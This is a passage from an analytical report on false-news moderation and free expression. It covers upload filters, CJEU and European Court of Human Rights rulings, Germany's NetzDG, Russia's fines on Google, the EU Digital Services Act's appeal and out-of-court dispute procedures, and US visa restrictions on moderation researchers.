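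However, the earlier decision concerned a different post. The second uploader has had no hearing and may be using the same material to say something else. Discussing the database of terrorist material that platforms share, Bloch-Wehba repeats the legal scholar Daphne Keller's point that an Islamic State video looks the same in a recruiting post and in a news report. If a hurried moderator, not a court, made the first decision, the filter also repeats any mistake in every later upload.

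### Whether better software solves the problem

*No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem*, a 2020 article by Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that a better filter makes fewer mistakes but still screens posts before anyone can read them.

Some lawmakers want to require filters because the technology has improved. They reason that a platform is negligent if it refuses to use a suitable tool. Llansó and colleagues reply that using a filter without regard for the harm it does to free expression could be just as negligent. They would keep filtering voluntary, with safeguards for users.

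The same paper also opposes compulsory automation because the technology was "neither reliable nor effective". That argument depends on accuracy, and it has weakened since 2020 because models have become much better at interpreting jokes and quotations. The objection to prior restraint therefore has to be justified on other grounds.

The World Health Organization's mistaken early advice on how COVID-19 spreads is the hardest case for defenders of filtering. A filter that perfectly enforced a rule against contradicting that advice would have blocked every warning about airborne spread. If platforms had instead removed the warnings after publication, some doctors and journalists would have read them first and could have argued that the rule was wrong.

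The argument does not apply to every filter. Llansó and colleagues note that people broadly accept pre-screening for malware, spam and child abuse material. People can debate a ban on child abuse images without seeing them, but they often need to see a disputed claim to find out whether it is false.

### What the EU's highest court requires of copyright filters

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law and is separate from the European Court of Human Rights, gives more weight to the accuracy of filters. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms that host large amounts of users' material are liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the CJEU to annul the parts of the article that lead to filtering, arguing that algorithms would block lawful posts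 before anyone had seen them.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU accepted that Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive in practice requires platforms to filter uploads and that this restricts freedom of expression, but it upheld the article because of its safeguards. The directive forbids platforms to block lawful uploads, such as quotations and parodies, and the court held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Rights holders must supply information that identifies their works before platforms have to block them. Users can complain about a block, which a person must then review.

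The judges also held that a platform need not block an upload if doing so would require the platform to assess independently whether the upload is lawful. Software can identify an entire film just by comparing two files, but if a user uploads one scene with her own commentary, someone has to decide whether she is quoting it, so the filter should let it through.

The judgment does not specify an acceptable error rate, and it concerns only copyright. But *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (Quintais, 2022) suggests that it could have implications for content moderation more widely.

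### Applying the same reasoning to false news

A law requiring platforms to filter out false news would have great difficulty meeting the CJEU's standard. A copyright filter checks whether an upload contains the same song as a file from the rights holder. There is no equivalent file for false news, because a fact-check covers a specific claim about a particular place and date. For example, the words "the hospital has run out of oxygen" may be false in a rumour, true in a nurse's post and part of a quotation in a spokesman's denial.

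Uploading someone else's film without permission is usually illegal, but most false news is legal. Even a filter that recognised every falsehood would therefore block lawful posts.

A government could try to avoid this problem by first outlawing a narrow kind of falsehood, such as giving the wrong date for an election. A filter could check posts against the official date, and few people have a good reason to state a different one. This is probably the best case for a filter against false news. But the filter might also block a warning such as "Ignore the message telling you to vote on Thursday", because it contains the wrong date.

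### Court orders and the ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post or to look for signs of illegal activity. An EU directive from 2000 contained a similar ban. The ban on general monitoring protects users as well as companies, because software that looks for one illegal post has to examine all the others. It does not stop TikTok from scanning uploads by choice. EFF says legal risk can make monitoring effectively compulsory even when no law directly requires it.

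Courts may still order monitoring in a specific case. In the CJEU's *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), an Austrian politician sued Facebook over a comment that called her a "corrupt oaf" and was defamatory under Austrian law. She also wanted the company to remove copies of the comment and equivalent statements.

The CJEU held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever uploads them. The order may also cover equivalent posts, which convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. But the court must specify what the platform should look for, and the differences in wording must not require the platform to assess the content independently. The judges expected the platform to rely on automated search tools.

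Under such an order, "she is an oaf, and corrupt too" would probably be equivalent, but "she takes money from lobbyists" would not, because it is a new factual claim. A news report about a court banning people from calling her a corrupt oaf repeats the insult but conveys a different message. Bloch-Wehba objects that the CJEU offered no evidence that Facebook's software could recognise such differences.

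Keller, writing for Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, also argues that if an order is lawful only when the platform needs no independent assessment, a court apparently cannot require employees to review and correct the filter's decisions. The condition spares platforms from having to judge speech, but it could leave those decisions to software. In the later copyright case, human review counted as a safeguard, but there the directive itself required it.

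The CJEU will soon have to consider these questions in a case about a false quotation. The German politician Renate Künast was a guest on a talk show in 2010 when another guest got a woman's name wrong. Künast told him that integration begins with him, as a German, remembering the woman's name. A widely shared meme misquotes her as saying that it begins with Germans learning Turkish. HateAid (2025), an organisation that supports Künast's case, reports that a Frankfurt court ruled in 2022 that Meta must itself search for and delete posts with the same meaning as the meme. Meta had argued that it lacked the technology to do so. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the dispute to the CJEU on 27 October 2026.

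Künast argues that a private person cannot hire 30 people to search the world for copies of the quotation. That is a good reason to make Meta do the searching, and her case suits a filter unusually well, because the quotation is short and both sides accept that she never said it. But the newsroom CORRECTIV, which published Nicolaus's article, has debunked the quotation several times, and a filter could also block posts that debunk it, because they normally repeat it.

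According to Etteldorf, the German court had paused the case in February 2025 to wait for another CJEU judgment, *Russmedia*. That case concerned an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. In December 2025 the CJEU held that data protection law could require the marketplace to check such advertisements before publishing them. According to a critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025), the judgment demands a comprehensive monitoring system. Keller (2026) warns in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that the judgment could lead platforms to remove far more lawful speech.

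The Hamburg data protection authority (2026) describes the duties more narrowly, in terms of commercial advertisements that contain sensitive personal data. On that reading, *Russmedia* has little effect on false news, but on the wider reading a platform might have to check a story about a politician's health before publishing it.

### A journalist re-uploads a debunked video

Suppose a 30-second video that appears to show officials burning ballots spreads two days before an election. Fact-checkers establish that it was filmed in another country five years earlier. The platform adds the video's fingerprint to a list and blocks further uploads of it. A journalist then makes a 90-second report that shows the whole video and explains where it came from.

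Suppose a user uploads a news report, a third of which is a hoax video on the platform's block list. Image matching will find the video, whatever she says about it. If the platform blocks every match, it will block her report. If it blocks only uploads in which a listed video takes up at least half the running time, her report will pass, but so will a copy of the hoax followed by a longer stretch of black screen.

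A language model that also analysed her commentary would do better, and current models could probably recognise such an explicit debunking. Her intent would be harder to recognise if she posted the video with only the words "They are sharing this again".

The fact-checkers rejected a claim about the footage, and she rejects it too, so their verdict is not a reason to block her report. Blocking it at upload would be a prior restraint on a true report about an election, and a successful appeal might come only after the vote. Removing the report five seconds after she posted it would be little better. An order like the one in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* should not cover her report, because the report conveys the opposite message to the claim. If the platform had to study her commentary to discover this, it would be making an independent assessment, which such an order is not allowed to require.

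The platform could instead publish matching uploads with an automatic label stating where and when the video was filmed. The label would be accurate on both the hoax and the journalist's report, so the software would not need to tell them apart. Some voters would still see the hoax and ignore the label, so the platform could also send the fastest-spreading copies to a reviewer, who could identify the journalism in a minute or two.

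## Government pressure on platforms to remove false news

Collateral censorship occurs when a platform or other intermediary removes lawful speech because it fears liability for what its users say. For example, a platform that could label a hoax video may block it instead if leaving it up could lead to a fine. A government can cause collateral censorship without ordering the removal of any lawful post, by punishing platforms for leaving up unlawful posts but not for removing lawful ones.

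### How fines and deadlines cause over-removal

In the earlier formula, a platform should remove a post if the probability that it breaks the rule exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the cost of a wrongful removal and H is the harm that a rightful removal averts. A company that considers only its own money would set C at the advertising revenue it loses, perhaps €1, and ignore the loss to the nurse and her patients. It would set H at the fine it expects for leaving up an unlawful post, perhaps €99. It would then remove every post with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful.

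These figures are illustrative, and real companies have other reasons to keep lawful posts up. Users may leave a platform that keeps deleting their posts, and journalists may report its mistakes. Some laws also punish only repeated failures, which lowers the expected fine for any one post. The theory therefore predicts that fines will increase over-removal, but not by how much.

Short legal deadlines push companies towards software. A platform that receives 10,000 complaints a day, each taking ten minutes to review, would need about 210 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If complaints jumped to 50,000 on election day, the platform could manage with about 330 reviewers if the law allowed a week to spread out the extra work, but would need more than 1,000 for that day if the law allowed only 24 hours. It would be much cheaper to let software remove every reported post that scores above a low threshold.

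In 2018 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned governments that disproportionate penalties are likely to lead to the restriction of lawful content, and that very short deadlines can encourage platforms to remove such content. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted this warning in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025).

### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required platforms with more than two million users to remove illegal content within 24 hours, or seven days in complex cases, or risk fines of up to €50 million (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*, 2018). The Digital Services Act largely superseded it in 2024.

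The German law required platforms to enforce existing criminal law, such as the offences of defamation and incitement, so it covered a false post only if the post was also a crime. It set fines for systematic failures but none for removing lawful posts. Some fines were for basic procedural failures. In 2022, Germany fined Telegram €5.125 million for lacking a reporting channel and a legal agent in the country, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026).

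The companies' first reports gave little sign of indiscriminate removal. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reported that platforms had rejected a large majority of complaints and that Twitter had found only about 11% required action. But companies also removed posts under their own standards. The Counter Extremism Project, which wants platforms to remove more extremist material, argued that companies could avoid the risk of severe liability this way. The rejection rates also do not show whether the posts platforms removed were illegal. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* reports that the German government's 2020 evaluation concluded that it lacked the data to judge the quality of these decisions.

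Researchers at the think tank The Future of Free Speech collected about 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in June and July 2023 for *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024). They tracked which comments disappeared, and legal experts then assessed the deleted ones under each country's law.

| | Germany | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
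| Facebook comments deleted | 0.58% | 1.19% | 0.46% |
| Share of those that were legal | 99.7% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| YouTube comments deleted | 11.46% | 7.23% | 4.07% |
| Share of those that were legal | 98.9% | 87.5% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that the German figures could reflect platforms' fear of NetzDG fines, but its researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the author had deleted a comment. Some of the deleted legal comments were spam, which a platform may have good reason to remove. In Sweden, which had no comparable law, about 95% of deleted comments were legal, so the share would probably have been high in Germany even without NetzDG. Comments on German Facebook pages disappeared half as often as comments on French ones. The YouTube figures fit the fear of fines better, because Germany had the highest deletion rate there.

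The study can't show the DSA's effects, because the researchers collected the comments before the Act began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. Reason (2024), an American libertarian magazine, nevertheless discussed it as evidence of how the DSA and similar laws were working.

Whether NetzDG was proportionate also depends on what it achieved. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after the law and that it reduced hate crimes against refugees by about 1% for each standard deviation of exposure. These benefits concern hate speech, and they do not show how many lawful posts platforms removed. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, concede that removing posts may distort online speech, and they recommend clear,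 narrow rules that follow existing law. Such rules would be harder to write for false news because most of it is legal.

### Google's fines in Russia

Russia put far more pressure on platforms than Germany did. From January 2021 its media regulator, Roskomnadzor, could seek large fines against platforms that failed to comply with its takedown requests within 24 hours. Companies that repeatedly refused faced fines of up to a fifth of their annual revenue. The banned material included "untrue socially important information", much the same category as in Avagyan's case.

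In September 2021 Roskomnadzor sent Google eight requests about YouTube. Google blocked five videos or channels for users in Russia but refused to block two other videos and a channel. One of the videos criticised the government's response to COVID-19 and supported the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A Moscow court fined Google about €87 million, or 5% of the combined Russian revenue of Google and its affiliates. In July 2022, after Google refused to block independent reports about the invasion of Ukraine, the court doubled the rate and fined it about €360 million.

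The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found in July 2025 that Russia had violated Article 10. It held that any measure forcing a platform to restrict content under threat of a penalty interferes with freedom of expression, and that Russia's fines had put considerable pressure on Google to censor YouTube. The Russian courts had not examined whether the videos were untrue, how many people had seen them or what harm they might do. They had assumed that anything departing from the official account was a threat. The Court concluded that Russia had effectively compelled platforms "to act as censors of political speech" on its behalf.

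On 22 January 2026, in *Gritsevich and Others v. Russia*, the Court applied the same reasoning to fines of 27.9 million roubles against Twitter and 70 million against Meta. Both companies had left up posts about protests in support of Navalny, and Roskomnadzor's requests had gone beyond the web addresses that prosecutors specified. Three judges decided these and 22 other applications together and added almost no new reasoning, because they treated the law as settled. The Court also found a violation where a Russian court had used the false-information offence to fine a man who accused President Putin of poisoning Navalny.

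These rulings may bring the companies little practical benefit. Russia left the Convention in September 2022 and, according to Courthouse News, was unlikely to acknowledge the Google judgment. The rulings matter more to the 46 countries that the Court still covers.

### Whether protecting platforms could hinder regulation

Google also complained about being ordered to restore accounts. In 2020 it had suspended those of Tsargrad, a Russian television channel whose owner was under American and EU sanctions. Russian courts ordered Google to restore them and set a daily penalty of 100,000 roubles that doubled every week. The European Court found a second violation of Article 10, holding that forcing Google to host the channel interfered with the company's right to choose what appears on its platform.

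Democratic governments could find this part of the judgment inconvenient, because some ways of protecting users also require platforms to host speech. If a court ordered TikTok to restore the nurse's warning, TikTok could argue that the order interfered with its own freedom of expression. In *Violation of Big Tech’s free speech rights by Russia*, McGonagle (2025) sees platforms' right to free expression as an emerging theme in the Court's case law.

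The worry is reasonable but easy to overstate, because an interference does not automatically violate the right and a government can still defend it under the three-part test. An order to restore a true warning about a hospital, backed by a moderate penalty, would be far easier to defend than Russia's treatment of Google. The court also said in its judgment that platforms that curate posts, including through algorithms, have "duties of care and due diligence" that may grow with the reach of the speech.

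Judge Pavli agreed with the result but complained that the Court had not explained what kind of rights a platform has. He asked what YouTube is if it is neither a publisher nor a carrier. He would allow governments to require due diligence from large platforms, especially around elections, but not to make them police speech that the Convention protects. He also thought that the Court should revisit *Appleby*, the shopping-centre case, because it no longer suits a world with large online platforms. Revisiting it might give users such as the nurse stronger rights against platforms, which would partly offset the platforms' own rights.

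### Liability in Brazil and deadlines in India

Brazil's Supreme Court expanded platforms' liability for users' posts in June 2025. A 2014 law had generally made them liable only if they disobeyed a court order. The judges ruled, by eight votes to three, that this did not protect people's rights enough. A platform may now have to pay damages if it leaves unlawful content up after someone complains. For defamation and similar offences, platforms are still liable only if they disobey a court order. For certain grave harms, including terrorism and attacks on democracy, a platform can be liable without a complaint if it systematically fails to act.

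False news is not one of the listed harms, but a false claim that soldiers have annulled an election could fall under attacks on democracy if it encourages a coup. If a platform removes a post under one of these grave categories, the user who wrote it can ask a court to restore it, but the platform owes her no compensation even if she wins. The ruling thus comes close to the simple model of collateral censorship, although a platform is not liable in these categories for an isolated post it misses.

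Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adds stricter rules for campaigns and revises them before elections. Its 2024 rules made platforms liable if they did not immediately remove certain content, including plainly untrue claims about the integrity of the vote. A platform will struggle to apply such a rule when a voter says that a machine at her polling station recorded the wrong candidate, because nobody can check the claim immediately.

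India relies on very short deadlines. In February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours, instead of the previous 36, to obey a takedown order from a court or an authorised official. It also gave them two hours to deal with complaints about intimate images shared without consent. A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its legal protection against liability for users' posts.

Officials can still use other powers to demand takedowns after the Bombay High Court's ruling against the government's fact-check unit. They can send the notices through Sahyog, a government portal. X challenged the system, but the Karnataka High Court rejected its case in September 2025.

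A three-hour deadline gives a platform almost no chance to check an official's claim. If the health ministry reported the nurse's post at midnight, the platform would have until 3 a.m. to find someone who knew how much oxygen the hospital had. It would probably remove the post first and might never look into it. The deadline is easier to justify for an intimate image, because the person shown can usually establish quickly that she did not agree to its publication.

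### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The EU's Digital Services Act keeps a milder form of liability for individual posts, under which a platform can be liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have additional duties that concern their systems as a whole.

Article 34 requires these services to assess at least once a year how their design and use could contribute to systemic risks. These include the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. For example, if a platform found that its recommendations spread invented stories about polling stations faster than corrections, it could change the ranking system, add links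 to the electoral authority or hire more reviewers before the vote. The assessment must also cover the risk of removing too much, because freedom of expression is one of the rights Article 34 lists.

A code on disinformation sets out these duties in more detail. Companies agreed on a voluntary code in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. In February 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, recognised it as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Signatories promise, among other things, to stop advertising money from reaching disinformation, act against fake accounts, work with fact-checkers and give researchers data. TikTok published its figures on misinformation removals under this code. Companies may stay out of the code, as X has since 2023, but those that sign can use it as evidence that they are reducing risks. Independent auditors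 check whether signatories keep their promises.

Defenders of the Act say that it regulates systems and does not restrict lawful speech. It does not make any post illegal, and a platform could reduce risks without removing any false claims. Judge Pavli contrasted its protections for users with Russian law. The first fine under the Act also fits this reading, since in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving up false posts.

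Critics reply that a platform threatened with large fines will remove lawful posts to show that it is reducing a vaguely defined risk. Jacob Mchangama, who now directs The Future of Free Speech, warned in 2022 that the Act would oblige large companies "to act as a privatized censor on behalf of governments", according to Reason. EFF thought the Act gave government agencies too much power to flag posts. President Macron of France and Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, added to these fears in 2023 when they raised the possibility of using it to shut down platforms during civil unrest, according to The Future of Free Speech. The EU backed away after civil society groups protested.

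The wording of the Act supports its defenders, but its critics have identified a weakness. A regulator can easily count the false posts a platform removed but may never learn that a true warning was removed too. A company that wants to look diligent therefore has more reason to report what it removed than what it left up. The Commission could correct this by asking for estimates of over-removal in every risk assessment and treating a high rate as a failure under Article 35. Repealing these duties altogether would carry a legal risk, since *Bradshaw* suggests that governments may have to protect elections from foreign disinformation.

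### The American visa restrictions

The US government has sided with the critics. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring Americans. In July it revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court judge and several of his colleagues and family members. After the fine on X, which Rubio called an attack on the American people, the government barred five Europeans from the country. One was Breton, who had written to X's owner, Elon Musk, in 2024 to warn of penalties if the platform did not curb illegal content. Two others led HateAid, which supports Künast's case against Meta. The other two, Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, led groups that studied hate and disinformation.

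An internal cable widened the policy in December 2025. It instructed consular officers to search visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation or efforts against misinformation, and to try to refuse those who had done such work. A coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations sued in March 2026. Some of its foreign members had stopped speaking in public, narrowed their research or planned to leave the country.

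On 14 July 2026 a federal judge suspended the policy while the case continues. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio*, the court found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it punished one side of a debate, while foreigners who argued for less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. The government said it was targeting only people who helped foreign governments censor, but it could not connect the private researchers and campaigners on its list to any use of government power.

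The judge accepted that the United States has a legitimate interest in protecting Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. He thought the Brazilian judges fitted this description and called Breton a closer case. He did not decide whether any individual ban was lawful. The suspension remains in force, and on 4 November 2026 the court confirmed that it covers a paragraph whose status the two sides had disputed, according to the case page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition.

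The opinion also undermines part of the American case against the DSA. It cites a Washington Post report that the State Department had looked for signs that EU member states were abusing the Act to censor online content and had found "no evidence". The Commission, not the member states, supervises the largest platforms on systemic risks, so this finding does not settle whether pressure from Brussels leads companies to remove lawful posts. Researchers could help answer that question, but the visa policy gave many of them a reason to avoid it.

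### Informal requests

Officials can also influence moderation informally, for example by emailing a platform to ask it to remove a post. Such a request is hard to assess under the three-part test because there may be no law, published order or record for a court to examine. The Council of Europe's 2018 recommendation tries to address this problem by applying the test to "any request, demand or other action" by public authorities to get a platform to restrict content.

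American law distinguishes persuasion from coercion. Officials may tell a platform that a claim about vaccines is false and urge it to act, but they may not threaten to punish it for refusing. Even a polite request might sound like a threat when it comes from an agency that can investigate the platform.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The plaintiffs had not shown that a particular official's request had caused a platform to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and some had started before the officials contacted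 them. The dissenting judges thought that one user, who ran health groups on Facebook, had shown enough of a connection between the officials' requests and Facebook's restrictions.

Suppose the health ministry emails a platform about "panic over oxygen", the company quietly lowers its removal threshold, and the nurse's post disappears that evening. She does not know about the email, and even if she found it, the company could say it would have changed the threshold anyway. Under *Murthy*, she would probably lose before a judge considered whether the ministry had made a threat. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in August 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour, but that the decisions were Meta's own. Both statements can be true, which is why causation is so difficult to prove.

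Officials can also press for less moderation. In 2020, after a platform attached a fact-check to one of President Trump's posts, he ordered agencies to review platforms' restrictions on speech, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. A congressional committee later demanded documents from the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation. The observatory wound down after that inquiry and private lawsuits led to the loss of its funding and leadership. A rule requiring governments to publish every request to a platform would expose pressure for either more or less moderation, although officials could still make threats by telephone.

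### Detection systems run by governments

Some governments run detection software themselves. In 2023 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor began using Oculus, a system that scans images and videos for material that Russian law bans. Such a tool lets a regulator find far more posts to complain about than its staff could. In *Google v. Russia*, the Russian courts had approved fines without checking whether the posts were false, so faster detection would lead to more fines approved without that check.

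France uses automated tools for a narrower task, finding foreign influence campaigns. Its agency Viginum, set up in 2021, collects public posts and looks for signs such as fake accounts and coordinated posting. It publishes many of its findings but cannot order a platform to remove anything. Viginum looks for foreign deception, not falsehood in general, so it should have no reason to investigate the nurse's post, even if the ministry insists that she is wrong.

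The three-part test applies directly to government software, but not to a platform's own software. An official who forwarded the government software's result as a takedown order would therefore need more than a high score to justify the order.

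## Notice, human review and appeal

A company that lets software remove every post that scores above a threshold knows that some removals will be wrong, but not which ones. The removals are therefore hard to defend as proportionate unless the company also finds and reverses the mistakes. Software also repeats its mistakes, so if it wrongly matches a nurse's warning to an old rumour, it will probably do the same to every colleague who shares the warning.

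### What an effective remedy requires

Article 2 of the Covenant requires states to give people an effective remedy for violations, to have a competent authority decide their claims, and to enforce any remedy granted. Article 13 of the European Convention guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority. A government that ordered a platform to remove a post could not meet these duties by referring the user to the platform's complaint form.

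Under the Guiding Principles, companies' complaint procedures should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, fair, transparent and compatible with human rights. Companies should also learn from complaints to prevent further harm.

When a platform removes a post, it must tell the author that it has done so and why, because she cannot contest a reason she does not know. Someone with the power to restore the post must then review it afresh while it is still useful, and the platform must carry out the decision. If the appeal shows that an automated match was wrong, the platform should also look for other posts removed because of the same match, instead of waiting for each author to complain.

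The EU's Digital Services Act makes most of these requirements law. Suppose the nurse lives in an EU country and posts her warning at 9 p.m., and software removes it five minutes later as a false claim about a shortage.

### The terms and the statement of reasons

The first safeguard applies before a user posts. Article 14 requires the platform's terms to explain its use of algorithms and human review and how to complain. The platform must also enforce those terms with due regard for freedom of expression, which gives the user an argument on appeal if it enforced them carelessly.

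Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect, so it should reach her at about 9:05 p.m. The statement must set out the facts the platform relied on, the rule she broke and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether the platform used software to detect the post or to help decide on its removal. If she knows nobody has read her post, she can explain it from the beginning.

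The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the Act gives no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail is enough. It cites research finding that more than 99.8% of statements in the EU database relied on a breach of the platform's terms, and that most gave little other detail. If a notice mentions only a "misinformation policy", the nurse has to guess whether the platform doubts the shortage, the date or the photograph.

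The disclosures about automation are also unreliable. Earlier studies reviewed by Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram, like X, reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but did not record those decisions as fully automated in the database. Some users may therefore have received the wrong information about whether a person or an automated system removed their posts.

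### The internal appeal

Article 20 gives the nurse at least six months to appeal to the platform, free of charge. The platform must answer in a "timely" manner, but the Act sets no deadline, so if she appeals at 9:30 p.m., she has no legal right to an answer that night.

Users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission. The procedure therefore corrects many mistakes, but the total covers every kind of rule, and most of the appeals did not concern false news.

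In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not challenge moderation decisions effectively, because they could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). These limits made Meta's appeal form badly suited to disputes about facts. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments to change it legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

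Meta must also reduce the number of clicks needed to report an illegal post from between 11 and 20 to two. This helps people who find harmful posts, but it could also lead to more mistaken or malicious reports against lawful ones.

Meta's promises do not cover how it handles a complaint after a user submits it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate posts. The campaign group Repro Uncensored, which has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence, what role software will play, and by when wrongful account suspensions will be lifted. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant. It is still investigating how Meta handles disinformation and the visibility of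 political content.

### What a human reviewer can add

Article 20 requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The Act applies this requirement to the decisions themselves, so the better reading is that a person must consider each appeal. A company could still argue that having one employee supervise software that handles 10,000 appeals is enough.

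Platforms would have needed about 8,600 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of the 165 million appeals over two years, assuming 1,600 working hours a year. At 30 seconds per appeal, they would have needed about 430. Half a minute may be enough to review a photograph that software mistook for nudity, but not to read the nurse's explanation, open three files and compare them with an old fact-check.

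Reviewers may also defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who sees the words "matches known false claim" beside the nurse's post may look for similarities to the rumour and overlook the different hospital. In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies require.

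In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the CJEU held that producing a score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a platform whose reviewers almost always follow an automated score has added very little human judgment. But the case concerned a different law, and courts may not extend it to appeals under the DSA.

TikTok reversed nearly three-quarters of the misinformation removals that EU users appealed in late 2025. This suggests that reviewers do not simply approve the first decision, although the figure does not show how carefully they considered the appeals that failed.

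Some reviewers also do not know the language of the posts they review. San Martín recounted that Meta had fewer than 50 people reviewing its Urdu queue in mid-2022. Reviewers who rely on a translation tool can get the literal meaning of a post but may miss a local joke or the nickname of a hospital.

A fluent reviewer with plenty of time can notice that the fact-check concerned another city, that the press release is a month old, or that a post is satire, and these checks would correct many of the software's errors. He may also find evidence that the software missed. But he can't inspect the nurse's storeroom, so if the only question left is whether the oxygen ran out tonight, he can't answer it any better than the software could.

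The new text box and attachments would help only partly. The nurse could send a photograph of an empty tank or a memo from her manager, but the reviewer could not easily tell whether either was genuine, and she might be fired for sending the memo. She would probably lose her appeal unless the platform had to produce evidence that her post was false. That requirement would also protect some liars who choose claims nobody can check, although the platform could still mark their posts as unconfirmed.

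### Out-of-court dispute bodies

If the platform rejects her appeal, the nurse can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21. She can also go there without appealing first. National regulators certify these bodies, and *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven of them. All are currently free for users. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and its decision does not bind the platform.

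Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other services. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The nurse's post could be in most EU languages, but she would have to fill in the form in one of seven.

The Centre first asks the platform for the removed post. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without seeing the post. It made 72% of its 10,200 decisions this way, mostly in disputes about suspended accounts. It was able to review the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. The table gives the overturn rates for reviewed cases, with the number of cases in brackets.

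| | Posts the platform removed | Posts the platform left up |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | | |
| Facebook | 55% (341) | 55% (599) |
| Instagram | 47% (167) | 71% (770) |
| TikTok | 49% (83) | 63% (564) |
| YouTube | no figure | 53% (227) |
| **Type of content** | | |
| Hate speech | 45% (77) | 70% (1,433) |
| Violence and crime | 60% (20) | 75% (183) |
| Adult nudity | 48% (229) | 61% (18) |
| Restricted goods | 65% (100) | 0% (19) |
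| Misinformation | 0% (12) | 31% (310) |

The Centre upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed, but 12 cases are too few to show that platforms rarely make mistakes in such removals. Even if one in five were wrong, a random sample of 12 would have about a 7% chance of containing no errors. Platforms may also have corrected their most obvious errors on internal appeal. The Centre asks whether a platform followed its own policies, so it would normally uphold a removal that correctly applied a rule, even if the rule itself restricts too much speech.

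About 96% of the misinformation cases the Centre reviewed came from people who wanted a post taken down, so for false news, people have so far mainly used it to challenge platforms' failure to remove posts. It rejected 69% of those complaints, which at least suggests that it does not automatically side with complainants.

Newer figures cover October 2025 to September 2026, overlapping the earlier period by six months. The Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The rate for YouTube was 93%, according to Haberler's *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı* (2026).

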